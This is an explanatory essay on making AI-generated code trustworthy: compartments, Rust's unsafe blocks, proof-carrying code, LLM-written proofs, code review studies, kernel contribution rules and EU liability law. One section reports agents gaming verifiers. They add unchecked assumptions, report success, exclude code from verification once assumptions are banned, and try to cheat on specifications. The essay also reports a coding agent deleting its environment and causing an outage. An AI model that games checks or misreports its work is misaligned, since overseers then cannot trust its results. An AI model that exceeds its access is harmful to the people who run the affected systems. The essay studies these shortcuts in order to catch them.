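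SECOMP comes with no measurements of running time. The 2018 paper cites earlier work on hardware that tags each word of memory. That hardware typically slowed programs by less than 10% but increased chip area by 110%. SECOMP allows only simple values such as numbers to pass between compartments, so a server would have to pass a request's text to the handler piece by piece instead of giving it a pointer. The researchers had tried the compiler only on very simple programs.

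The theorem also doesn't cover secrecy. In the tag-based version of the 2018 system, a compartment can't write to another compartment's memory but can read it. A compromised handler could copy another client's data into its own response, and the server would deliver that response over the correct connection.

### Rust's unsafe blocks

Programmers already widely use a similar boundary in Rust. Ordinary Rust code can't cause undefined behavior unless something it relies on is faulty. Code inside blocks marked `unsafe` can follow raw pointers and call C functions, and the compiler doesn't check that it does so correctly. *A Trace-based Approach for Code Safety Analysis* (2025) states that a function marked safe is sound only if no program without `unsafe` code of its own can cause undefined behavior by calling it.

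This condition also determines which code is at fault. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) treats an unsound function as defective even if no existing program calls it incorrectly. Suppose a human-written function is marked safe but its `unsafe` code crashes on certain arguments, and a generated handler passes one of them. The function is at fault because the handler satisfied every rule that the compiler enforces. If the function had been marked `unsafe` and its requirements documented, the handler would be at fault.

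The proposed fix for the unsound function in the Bun port is to mark it `unsafe`. This would make callers responsible for using the function correctly, but it would not make the function itself safer.

A project can put the generated handler in a Rust package that forbids `unsafe` with one line of code. The compiler then rejects any `unsafe` block in that package, and Rust checks array indexes at run time, so the handler can't corrupt the server's memory if the libraries are sound. It also can't turn a guessed connection number into a usable connection, because the standard library marks that operation `unsafe`. But safe Rust code can open new connections and files, so the server would still need a sandbox or a monitor to enforce the whole rule.

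The unchecked part of a program can stay small as the program grows. *Tock* (2026) reports that the amount of `unsafe` code in Tock, an operating system written in Rust, has held steady for a decade while its kernel grew significantly. The small amount makes careful review more realistic. A mistake in `unsafe` code can still cause vulnerabilities anywhere in the program, because Rust doesn't confine the damage as compartments do.

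Models now write some of the boundary code. *Crustify* (2026) uses agents to generate safe Rust interfaces to C libraries and tests them for errors. This reverses the arrangement in the server example, because the generated code contains the `unsafe` blocks and human-written programs rely on it to be sound. *UnsafeChecker* (2026) describes such an interface as a contract the compiler doesn't check. A project that forbids `unsafe` in its own code but imports a generated interface has moved the risk into that interface.

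Run-time checks can help protect trusted code. Existing tools for finding memory errors test all of a Rust program, including the parts the compiler has already checked. *SafeFFI* (2025) proposes concentrating the checks where safe and `unsafe` code meet, which should reduce their overhead.

### Proving some obligations and checking the rest

SCIO\* uses proof for the whole server and run-time checks for the whole handler, while gradual verification chooses between the two for each obligation. The programmer writes a partial specification and marks it as incomplete. The verifier proves what it can and adds run-time checks for whatever depends on the missing information. If the known facts contradict the specification, the verifier rejects the program.

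*Gradual C0* (2022) does this for C0, a small language based on C. Suppose the specification of `write_to` requires its first argument to be the current client:

```c
if (use_saved)
    write_to(saved[i], page);    /* can't prove it: add a check */
else
    write_to(client, page);      /* proved: no check */
```

The verifier can prove the second call correct from the code. For the first, it can't determine what `saved[i]` contains, so it adds a comparison that runs only on that path. If the comparison fails, the usual rule for preconditions assigns fault to the caller, which is the handler.

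On average, this approach had 11% to 34% less run-time overhead than checking every obligation while the program runs. That figure doesn't measure how much slower the program is than one with no checks. Gradual verification suits developers who want to merge a handler now and specify more of it later, because each new proof can remove a check. But the tool puts its checks into the program's source code, so it can't protect against a component that arrives already compiled.

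### Safe handlers that do the wrong thing

A handler can pass all of SCIO\*'s checks and still be useless. If it returns an error for every request, the server will send every client a 400 response, and the theorem that every request gets a response will still be true. A handler that sends the same valid page to everyone would also pass. To rule out such handlers, someone would have to specify the handler's actual job, including which page belongs to which request.

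A handler written in C or Rust can also run forever. Neither memory safety nor a compartment prevents that, so the server needs a time limit as well.

The rule about connections also has a gap, because it restricts where the handler writes but not what it writes. If the handler can read every customer's records, it can send one customer's order history to another over the second customer's own connection without breaking the rule. Wu and colleagues found that agents are prone to this kind of mistake. The server can prevent much of this by looking up the current client's records itself and giving the handler only those.

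## Can generated code arrive with a proof that it is safe?

Generated code can arrive with a proof that it is safe if somebody has stated precisely what "safe" means. For example, a model can write a function together with a proof that it never reads outside an array, and the user's computer can check the proof before running the function. SCIO\* has to check an unverified handler while it runs, but code with a valid proof needs no runtime checks for the properties proved.

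*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed attaching safety proofs to programs that users wanted to run inside an operating system's kernel, where one bad memory access can crash the whole machine. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) set out the theory and extended the approach to other programs.

### How proof-carrying code works

The method has two parties, a producer who supplies the code and a consumer who wants to run it:

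1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. It lists the permitted operations and the condition for each, what the code may assume when it starts, and what it must ensure when it finishes.
2. The producer compiles the program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the machine code and the proof together.
3. The consumer's computer works out from the code it received what the proof has to establish. A small checker then tests whether the proof establishes it.
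4. If the proof passes, the consumer can run the program any number of times without further checks.

In Necula's system, every instruction that reads memory creates an obligation to show that the address is readable. He worked with assembly language, but a C function shows the same idea:

```c
int get(int *a, int n, int i) {    /* generated */
    if (i < 0)  return 0;
    if (i >= n) return 0;
    return a[i];
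}
```

Suppose the policy guarantees that `a` points to an array of `n` integers when the function starts. It also has one rule for showing that an element is readable:

```
if array(a, n) and 0 ≤ k and k < n, then readable(a, k)
```

The consumer's tool works backward from the read to the start of the function:

| Position | What must be true there |
|---|---|
| Just before `return a[i]` | readable(a, i) |
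| Before the second test | if i < n, then readable(a, i) |
| Before the first test | if i ≥ 0 and i < n, then readable(a, i) |
| At the start | for every a, n and i: if array(a, n), i ≥ 0 and i < n, then readable(a, i) |

The two early returns add no obligations because they read no memory. The producer has to prove the last row, and the proof is short:

```
1. array(a, n)       assumed: the policy guarantees it
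2. i ≥ 0             assumed: the first test did not return
3. i < n             assumed: the second test did not return
4. readable(a, i)    from 1, 2 and 3, by the policy's rule
```

The checker only has to confirm that the obligation allows these three assumptions and that line 4 follows from the rule. Checking a proof is quick and simple, even though finding one can take a long time. Necula writes that a basic version of his checker takes a couple of pages of code.

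### Why the producer needs no trust

Suppose an attacker intercepts the function and changes `i >= n` to `i > n`, so the function can read one element past the end of the array. The consumer's tool then derives a different obligation, in which the second test guarantees only that i ≤ n. Line 3 of the proof no longer matches, so the checker rejects the proof. The attacker can't write a new proof either, because the policy has no rule that makes `a[n]` readable.

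If the attacker instead changes the first `return 0` to `return 7`, the obligation stays the same and the proof still passes. The function may give a wrong answer, but it still never reads outside the array. Any change to the code or the proof is either detected or leaves the code safe under the policy.

A signature or build attestation shows where code came from, but trusted people also make mistakes. With a proof, the consumer doesn't need to know whether a careful engineer, an unreliable model or an attacker wrote the code. Code with a proof can also run faster. Necula's hand-written network filters ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters in the interpreted language that kernels commonly used for safety.

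The difficulty was producing the proofs. Necula doubted that his proof method would scale to realistic programs and hoped compilers could generate the proofs instead. Language models now offer another way to get them.

### Proof-carrying code completions

*Vision Paper: Proof-Carrying Code Completions* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) adapted the method to coding assistants. The producer is the company that runs the model, and the consumer is a programmer with an ordinary computer who may not trust the model or the company.

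Most programmers could not write a formal policy, so they would choose a property from a list, such as "no file path contains `..`", and reuse it for every request. The system then puts matching preconditions on the functions that can do damage, such as the one that opens a file. Generated code can reach files only through those functions, so it has the chosen property if it satisfies all their preconditions. The model writes in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. If verification fails, the system sends the errors back to the model, which gets up to five attempts.

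The researchers tried their prototype on one task with a 2023 version of GPT-4. The task was to write a function that adds a file name to the folder `/home/user/documents/`. Without the system, GPT-4 wrote Python code that just joined the two strings, so a name like `../../../etc/passwd` would lead out of the folder. With the system, its Dafny code passed on the first attempt and cost about 11 cents. A single task can't establish a success rate, and the researchers wrote the preconditions by hand, a step the full design would automate.

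The way the code passed is also revealing. In simplified form:

```dafny
method CreateFullPath(filename: string) returns (fullPath: string)
    requires !has_dangerous_pattern(filename)
{
    fullPath := Join("/home/user/documents/", filename);
}
```

The function never checks the name. GPT-4 gave it a precondition that makes the caller responsible for doing so. That works if the caller is also verified, but if an ordinary web server passes in a name from a form, nobody checks it. In Necula's scheme, the consumer decides what the code may assume when it starts running, so the producer can't shift the check to the caller. A project that uses Dafny could get the same protection by writing the preconditions itself and forbidding the model to add any.

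### Full and partial guarantees for C

Most existing software isn't written in Dafny. *Towards Automated Verification of LLM-Synthesized C Programs* (Mukherjee and Delaware, 2024) presents SynVer, a system for C. A person writes a precondition and a postcondition, GPT-4o writes the function, and a verifier based on the proof assistant Coq tries to prove that the function meets that specification.

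SynVer makes the proof easier by restricting the code. Proving something about a loop normally requires a loop invariant, a fact that holds before every pass, and finding one can be hard. SynVer therefore prompts the model to write functions that call themselves instead of using loops. Such a function may, however, run out of stack space on a very long list.

The verifier proved 41 of 48 small programs without help, and a person had to finish the other seven. It also exposed a mistake by GPT-4o, which had to build a one-sided search tree from a list of keys but inserted the keys without sorting them. GPT-4o corrected this only when the third prompt explicitly told it to sort.

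*Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial guarantee that needs no specification from the user. For each of 17 tasks, such as solving a sudoku or filtering a log file, GPT-5.1 wrote a C program and a set of assertions about it. Bounded model checkers then tested each assertion, and Viverra added the confirmed ones to the program as comments in plain English. The checkers confirmed 474 of the 514 assertions outright and another five assuming that earlier ones hold.

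These guarantees apply to a reduced program. The model first changes the code so that no loop runs more than five times, and the checkers examine only that version. An assertion can hold there and still fail in the program the user receives. ESBMC, one of the checkers Viverra uses, failed to detect the overflowing counter in the contest programs for a similar reason.

In a study with 400 task completions, crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions about the programs, with or without the comments. The comments improved accuracy on eight of the ten questions, in one case from 40% to 100%. But the researchers had based each question on a confirmed assertion, so the comments largely contained the answers. The study is decent evidence that people read and understand such comments, but it didn't test whether the comments help them find bugs.

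### What models could prove in 2026

As *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains, a verified program consists of code, a specification and a proof. Results depend heavily on which of these the model has to write.

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, tested proofs for existing code on VeriContest, a collection of competitive-programming problems in Rust. They used Verus, which checks Rust code with an automated solver, and Lean, a proof assistant. *P³* (2026) asked models for both code and proof, one function at a time, and Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, did the same for whole projects. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, started from only an English description.

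| The model received | The model wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code and specifications for 1,007 short Rust programs | Proofs in Lean | Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them |
| Code and specifications for the 50 programs with the longest known proofs | Proofs in Verus | Claude Opus 5.5 proved 49 |
| Specifications for 189 single functions | Code and proofs in Lean | Gemini 3 Pro completed 72% |
| Specifications for 43 whole projects | Code and proofs in Lean | GPT-5.5 completed 27 |
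| English descriptions of 687 short programs | Specifications, code and proofs | Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 7.8% of attempts |

Models quickly got better at writing proofs. When VeriContest came out in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, produced an acceptable Verus proof for only 14% of the problems on its first attempt. By October, proving the whole collection in Lean took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per proof. Part of the improvement came from letting the model see its errors and try again. On the 50 hard Verus problems, Opus 5.5 proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Opus 5.5 may also have seen the published Verus proofs in training, but nobody had written Lean proofs for these problems before.

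One of the programs reverses the digits of a number. Starting from 123, its two variables go through these values:

```
(123, 0)   (12, 3)   (1, 32)   (0, 321)
```

The model had to find a loop invariant, and it found that finishing the reversal from any of these pairs gives the same answer. It then proved that each pass of the loop preserves this property. The whole proof took about two minutes.

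Whole projects are harder because their parts depend on each other. In Vero's tests, GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects within the 90-minute limit. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. The remaining specifications often depended on facts about the whole project, which an agent had to discover, prove once and reuse. These models are older than Opus 5.5, so the figures probably understate what the best models could do by the end of the year.

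Agents have already produced fairly large systems with proofs of safety properties alone. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes about 78,000 lines of security software, including encryption, secure network connections and a messaging client, nearly all of it written by agents using GPT-5.5 and later Opus 4.8. The code is in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for verification, and the verifier proved all 49,280 proof obligations. For most modules, the proofs show that the code has no overflows, out-of-bounds accesses or reads of uninitialized memory. Only a few of the simpler components, such as the AES cipher, are also proved to compute the right result.

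Philipp estimates that one encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision, compared with six weeks of work for a junior developer on a similar implementation. This is a single comparison, but together with the cost of the Lean proofs, it suggests that proof is now practical for much more software. Writing the right specification is now harder than proving that the code meets it.

### What the user still has to trust

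The specification is the largest remaining risk. One of Philipp's agents wrote the SSH code that derives encryption keys by hashing several values together, but it put two of the values in the wrong order. The verifier proved every obligation because none concerned the order. The mistake became apparent only when the program connected to OpenSSH, a separate implementation, and the first encrypted message failed.

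Specifications also often leave out speed. The system in *AxDafny* (2026) produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems, but only six of them passed the original tests. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and two used too much memory.

*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) avoids writing a new specification by having agents prove that a faster program is equivalent to the existing one. Such a proof would be a stronger guarantee than the tests Sumner relied on for the Bun port, but the new program would inherit any bugs in the old one's behavior.

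The user also has to trust the checker. Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a relatively small core program, has checked every step. Dafny and Verus use the model's annotations as hints, and an automated solver finds the rest of the proof. The user has to trust both the verifier and the solver, which are much larger than Necula's checker.

A proof about source code also depends on the tools that process the code. The Lean proofs for VeriContest are about translations of the Rust programs. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of the translations on 19,555 test cases and found no differences, which is good evidence that the translations are accurate, but not a proof. Philipp's programs go through an ordinary compiler, which could introduce an error after verification. Necula's proofs are about the machine code, so whoever runs the code doesn't need to trust a compiler.

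Finally, a proof depends on assumptions about the environment. Philipp's verifier can't analyze the code that opens network connections or gets random numbers from Linux, so it assumes that this code satisfies its contracts. An encryption function can also compute the right result and still leak a secret key through its running time. The proof doesn't cover such leaks, so Philipp tested for them with separate tools.

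### Proofs that pass without proving much

An agent that can't prove something may look for an easier way to pass. In Dafny, it could write:

```dafny
method get(a: array<int>, i: int) returns (r: int)
{
    assume {:axiom} 0 <= i < a.Length;   // nobody has proved this
    r := a[i];
}
```

Dafny treats an assumption as true without checking it, so a false one can make it accept a function that can read outside an array. One of Philipp's agents added such an assumption in SPARK and reported success. After he banned the practice, the agent began excluding code from verification instead. In Vero's tests, GPT-5.5 left some specifications unproved, and the graders rejected 14% of these because the model had tried to cheat on them.

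The specification can also be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
    ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
{ m := 0; }
```

The proof is valid, but for the list 5, 3, 7 the function returns 0.

Weak specifications can make verification success rates almost meaningless. When Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method with Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of tasks. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and 1.9% had one that referred to a separately stated specification. For the rest, Dafny had checked basic properties, such as whether the code finishes, but not whether it did what it was supposed to do. In the researchers' own system, which requires a link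 to a specification, 11% to 15% of fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although errors in translation or in the tests could also explain some failures.

Each shortcut needs its own check:

| Shortcut | How to catch it |
|---|---|
| Assuming the missing fact | List every assumption behind the proof and reject any that are not on an approved list |
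| Changing the code or the theorem | Compare both with the originals, or copy only the agent's own work into a fresh project |
| Excluding code from verification | Have a person review each exclusion, since some are legitimate |
| Writing a specification that is too weak | Test whether the specification rejects answers known to be wrong |
| Writing preconditions that contradict each other | Ask the verifier to prove something false inside the function |

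The last check works because anything follows from a contradiction. If the verifier can prove a false statement, the preconditions are contradictory and no caller can satisfy them, so the proof is worthless. Kamran and colleagues ran this check on GPT-4's function, and it passed.

Serbanuta and colleagues applied the first two checks to every proof. The theorem had to match the original exactly, and the proof could rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Both checks are strict and automatic, so they reliably stop an agent from cheating on a given specification. Testing for weak specifications is less reliable because it depends on which wrong answers somebody thought to include.

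### Where blame falls

If the proof fails, the consumer rejects the code without running it. The producer still has to supply a proof, but the code may be correct. In SynVer's final results, every goal the verifier left open concerned a correct program. A failed proof therefore means only that nobody has shown the code to be safe, so failed proofs can't be counted as bugs. The specification can also be at fault, if no program could satisfy it. Vero lets agents submit a proof of this, which shows that the code is not at fault and what the benchmark's authors need to fix.

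If the proof passes but the specification was wrong, the specification is to blame, because the code did what was specified. This is easier to record if the specification is treated as a separate party, as the contract is under Dimoulas and colleagues' indy rules. Correcting the specification can then move the blame to the code. Once someone adds the correct order of values to the SSH specification, the agent's code no longer passes and is at fault, just as a more precise contract moved the blame from `primes` to `sift`.

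As with `read_u32`, the verdict also depends on the precondition. If a web server passes `../../../etc/passwd` to `CreateFullPath`, the fault counts as the server's, even though the model chose the precondition.

If an assumption about the environment was false, the fault lies in whatever was supposed to make it true. The proof for `get` assumes that the array has `n` elements. If the consumer's code passes an eight-element array and sets `n` to 10, `get` may read past the end, and the fault is in the consumer's code.

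Verified code can meet its specification and still be unsafe if the specification rests on a false assumption. Suppose the documents folder contains a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, called `notes` that leads to the password file. The name `notes` satisfies the precondition, so the function and its caller both meet their specifications. The mistake is assuming that a path without `..` stays inside the folder. The code that opens files could catch this by checking where the path really leads, so even verified code can benefit from a sandbox.

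## Which people and organisations answer for a failure?

When a contract system blames `sift`, it identifies the code that broke an obligation. Somebody still has to repair the function and may have to pay for the damage. If a person wrote `sift`, that person is the obvious one to ask for a repair, but if a model wrote it, the candidates include the developer who requested it, the reviewer who approved it, the company that runs the model and the company that sells the finished program.

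Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Software Engineer*, argue that this difference partly explains why developers trust human-written code more, even though it has bugs too. A human author makes "passing the blame" possible. Colleagues can ask the author to explain the code, and they often accept it partly on the author's reputation. The researchers acknowledge that this argument has limits because programmers leave their jobs. The article is an opinion piece and offers no measurements.

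Roychoudhury and colleagues propose four other sources of trust. An agent could write tests along with the code, deriving the expected results from the written requirements. It could infer what each existing function is supposed to do and use that to justify its changes. It could supply a proof. Guardrails could also filter malicious text before the model reads it and scan the code the model writes.

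All four proposals provide evidence about the code, but none makes anyone responsible for acting when that evidence is wrong. A project that adopts them still has to decide who that will be.

### A break that became a continue

Schneier on Security's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes a failure with several possible culprits. A model was reorganizing a program for sketch.dev, which makes a coding agent. While moving code from one file to another, it changed a `break` to a `continue`. An invented loop shows the effect:

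```python
while True:
    item = fetch_next()
    if item is ERROR:
        log("fetch failed")
        break              # after the move: continue
    process(item)
```

After logging an error, the program leaves the loop with `break` but tries again with `continue`. If the error persists, `continue` makes the program loop forever. At sketch.dev, this infinite loop crashed the system.

flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle*, a response by the security writer Davi Ottenheimer, quotes the team's account of how the change got through. A person would have cut the text and pasted it into the new file, so any difference would have been deliberate. The agent instead wrote one patch that deleted the old text and another that inserted a new copy, and it made a mistake in the copy. The reviewer saw a long block of deletions and a long block of nearly identical insertions, and missed the one word that differed.

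The developer had asked for a move and accepted a change that did more. The reviewer approved it, but computers are better than people at comparing long passages. The toolmaker had given the agent no way to copy text exactly, and the project had no automatic check that caught the difference. Git's `--color-moved` option can highlight blocks that moved unchanged, which would probably have made the altered line stand out. A test with a persistent error would have caught it too, but one reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that programmers often skip tests of error handling because they seem to take more effort than they are worth.

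Any of these four changes could have prevented the crash, so the but-for test produces the same kind of tie as it did for the null pointer. People who discussed the incident disagreed about what to change:

- The sketch.dev team gave its agent a clipboard, so that it could copy text byte for byte.
- Ottenheimer called this a shortsighted technical fix for a human problem. He wants a named person to vouch for every generated change and take responsibility for its consequences.
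- Schneier wrote that particular patches could prevent this exact failure, but that the larger problem is much harder to solve.

The clipboard seems the better answer to this bug. As Ottenheimer notes, people had already reviewed, merged and deployed the change. Putting one of their names on it would not have made the altered word easier to see. He also suggests lighter review for trivial changes and stricter review for changes to logic, but moving code looks trivial, so this change might well have received the lighter review. His proposal makes more sense as a way to ensure that somebody investigates afterward and improves the process. It doesn't conflict with the clipboard, which leaves the agent free to make other kinds of changes.

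Sketch.dev built the agent, used it and reviewed its work, so it had nobody else to hold responsible. Even within one company, people can disagree about whether to blame the tool or its users for a failure. Tech Brew's *a vibe check for ai coding* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage of Amazon Web Services by deleting and recreating part of its environment. Amazon attributed the problems to people. Both accounts could be true if somebody gave the agent more power than it needed. Amazon also reportedly began requiring senior engineers to sign off on junior developers' AI-assisted changes, which would put more responsibility on reviewers, but a spokesperson disputed that report.

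### The Linux kernel drops its label

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the person who submits a patch to review all the AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility for the contribution. Every patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, which a human must add because AI agents are not allowed to.

Until the autumn of 2026 the Linux kernel project also asked for the "Assisted-by" tag, which at first named the model. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the name with "LLM", because naming models advertised software companies for free and gave maintainers little information. The kernel documentation still had that shorter form in September, but by early November it no longer asked for a tag.

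Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) explains why developers wanted to remove the tag that discloses AI use. About 10% of the 18,533 commits prepared for Linux 7.3 had the tag, but developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it. Maintainers didn't follow it consistently either. In July, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, noted that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags from patches before applying them.

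Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, initially wanted to keep the tag so he could review such patches differently, but he later supported removing it. The developer Laurent Pinchart argued that clear expectations are useful even if some people ignore them. Torvalds objected to any rule against using particular tools and said developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

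Contributors should still disclose how they made a patch, but in a different place. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes LWN's report that developers suggested putting the information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers can use it there, but it doesn't automatically enter the permanent commit history. This fits the kernel's general guidelines on generated content, which the Linux kernel documentation bases on reviewers' limited time and their trust in submitters.

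LPAR complains that without the tag, nobody will be able to tell whether a model introduced a serious defect. Removing the tag does not change the submitter's responsibility, which depends on the sign-off. It does hinder research such as Georgia Tech's vulnerability count, which relies on signatures in commits, but the loss is limited because a missing tag never showed that a person had written the code.

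This responsibility is mostly to other developers. Maintainers can ask the submitter for a fix, revert the patch or refuse the next one. The kernel's license, version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), disclaims warranties and liability as far as the law allows, so the rule does not entitle users to compensation.

### Copyright and safety

Project rules about generated code often address copyright and safety together, although solving one problem may not help with the other. A contributor who signs off on a Linux kernel patch certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. They could truthfully certify this for a function with a use-after-free bug.

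NetBSD, another operating system, adopted a rule in May 2024 under which generated code is presumed "tainted" and needs written approval from the project's core team before anyone commits it. "Tainted" here refers to uncertain licensing, not to taint analysis, which tracks untrusted data through a program. The rule would require this approval for a generated function with a complete proof of memory safety, but not for a buggy function written by a person.

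In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned contributions made with the help of AI language tools, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. Better checking could remove the concern about quality, but it would not settle the other two.

| Rule | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Linux: a human certifies the right to submit the code | Copyright |
| Linux: a human reviews all generated code | Safety and quality |
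| Linux: an assistant that finds a nontrivial bug tries to reproduce it, then tests its fix | Safety and quality |
| NetBSD: generated code needs written approval | Copyright |
| Gentoo: no AI-assisted contributions | Copyright, quality and ethics |

The kernel's procedure for bugs is the most practical of the safety rules. It requires an assistant to state what it could not build or test, and forbids the assistant from sending anything itself, so the human submitter has something to check before taking responsibility.

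Labels may matter more for copyright than for safety. LPAR cites US Copyright Office guidance that people who register a work containing AI-generated material should claim only the human-authored parts. The kernel contains decades of code that people wrote before AI coding tools existed, so LPAR goes too far in concluding that without labels nobody could enforce the GPL on Linux in the United States. Contributions that mix human-written and generated code could still raise difficult questions, but the old tag would not have answered them because it did not identify the generated lines.

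### Can reviewers carry the responsibility?

Rules that make a person responsible for generated code assume that the person can review it properly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to test whether labeling code as machine-generated changes how people review it. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organizations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. Labels attributed some passages to CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool, and included the supposed prompt.

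The researchers took all the code from human-written open-source projects and added some faults and poor style. Some participants saw each passage with a label and others saw it without one, so any average difference in how they read it should come from the label.

Participants looked at labeled code for longer. They spent about 5 extra seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15, and about 15 extra seconds (60%) on a more complex passage of 25 lines. There was little difference for very short passages. The researchers measured how closely people read by the distance their eyes jumped between stops, which stayed about the same. Many participants believed they had reviewed the labeled code more thoroughly, but by this measure they had not.

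Khojah and colleagues did not measure whether participants found more of the planted faults, so the extra time could have helped or the label could have only distracted them. Reviewers also treated the labeled code differently depending on their expectations. One test manager expected fewer logical errors from a model than from a person and paid less attention to the labeled code, whereas a developer searched it for logical errors that tests might miss.

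The prompt may be more useful than the label. Fourteen participants used it, and seven of them compared the code with what somebody had asked for. At sketch.dev, a prompt with only the instruction to move the code would have given the reviewer a precise requirement, but the altered word would still have been hard to notice.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries how they review pull requests. Each answered matching questions about pull requests from human developers and those generated mainly by AI. About 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-generated pull requests.

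| What reviewers reported | Human-authored requests | AI-authored requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Working through critical cases themselves most often convinces them to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They usually block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership often makes them pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

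The answers about ownership support Roychoudhury and colleagues' point about passing the blame. Reviewers want to know who can explain the change and who will maintain it. Rahman and colleagues suggest that tools should show where code came from and distinguish an agent's claims from evidence that a person has confirmed.

These figures are self-reported by reviewers, and asking the same person to compare the two kinds of request may encourage them to report a difference. Experiments on actual decisions give less clear results. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a change labeled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. In a smaller study by Tang and colleagues, 28 students checked and repaired generated code,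 and those who knew its origin put in more effort and did better on some measures.

Workload may also prevent careful review, even when reviewers intend it. At the company that He and colleagues followed, human review became less common as the volume of changes grew. If more than half of reviewers need to work through the critical cases themselves, each approval takes time that such a company may not give them. A reviewer can reasonably answer for a change if it is small, somebody can explain it, and the reviewer has enough time to check it and the authority to block it. Without those conditions, naming a responsible reviewer mostly determines who gets criticized after a failure.

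### Compensation under EU law

Liability law, rather than project rules or review policies, decides who compensates an injured user. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers certain kinds of harm. It explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products. Member states must write the new rules into national law.

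Suppose the sketch.dev loop were part of a home heating controller. A sensor fails in winter, the program gets stuck, the heating stops and a pipe bursts. The householder would have to prove that the controller was defective, that the burst pipe caused damage and that the defect caused that damage. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

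The householder would not have to prove that anyone was careless, so the manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that a model wrote the faulty line or that a competent reviewer missed it. The manufacturer may have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but a text comparison would have revealed this one. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects it introduces in later software updates, so it would still be liable if an agent had written the loop for an update a year after the sale.

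Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and they can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove. Records of how a company tested and reviewed generated code could therefore matter, even though the code's origin doesn't change who is liable.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes even if the owner also uses them privately. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim. A business that lost sales during an outage like sketch.dev's would have to rely on its contract or other national law.

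It is less clear whether the company behind the model could also be liable. The makers of defective components can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the product, and the directive treats AI systems as software. But its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that introduce the law, state that mere source code is not a product. A model provider could argue that it supplied only source code, and that the manufacturer turned it into a product. Courts have not yet had a chance to decide. A manufacturer that has to compensate a householder may try to recover the money from the toolmaker, but its contract with the toolmaker can't reduce what it owes the householder.

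### Security duties before anyone is harmed

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security duties that manufacturers must meet even if no one has been harmed. It covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

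A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Once the main duties apply, it must also assess security risks, keep a list of the software components it uses and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. The most serious violations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

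These duties also apply regardless of where the code came from. If an agent adds a package to a product, the manufacturer must exercise due diligence on that package, just as if an employee had chosen it. The checks on invented and abandoned packages are therefore part of a legal duty for companies that sell such products in the EU. A function that an agent writes directly into the product must meet the same security requirements as the manufacturer's other code.

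Both laws treat volunteers differently from companies. The Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The Cyber Resilience Act does not impose a manufacturer's duties on people who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for. It also places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that provide sustained support for software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but they do not face fines under the Act.

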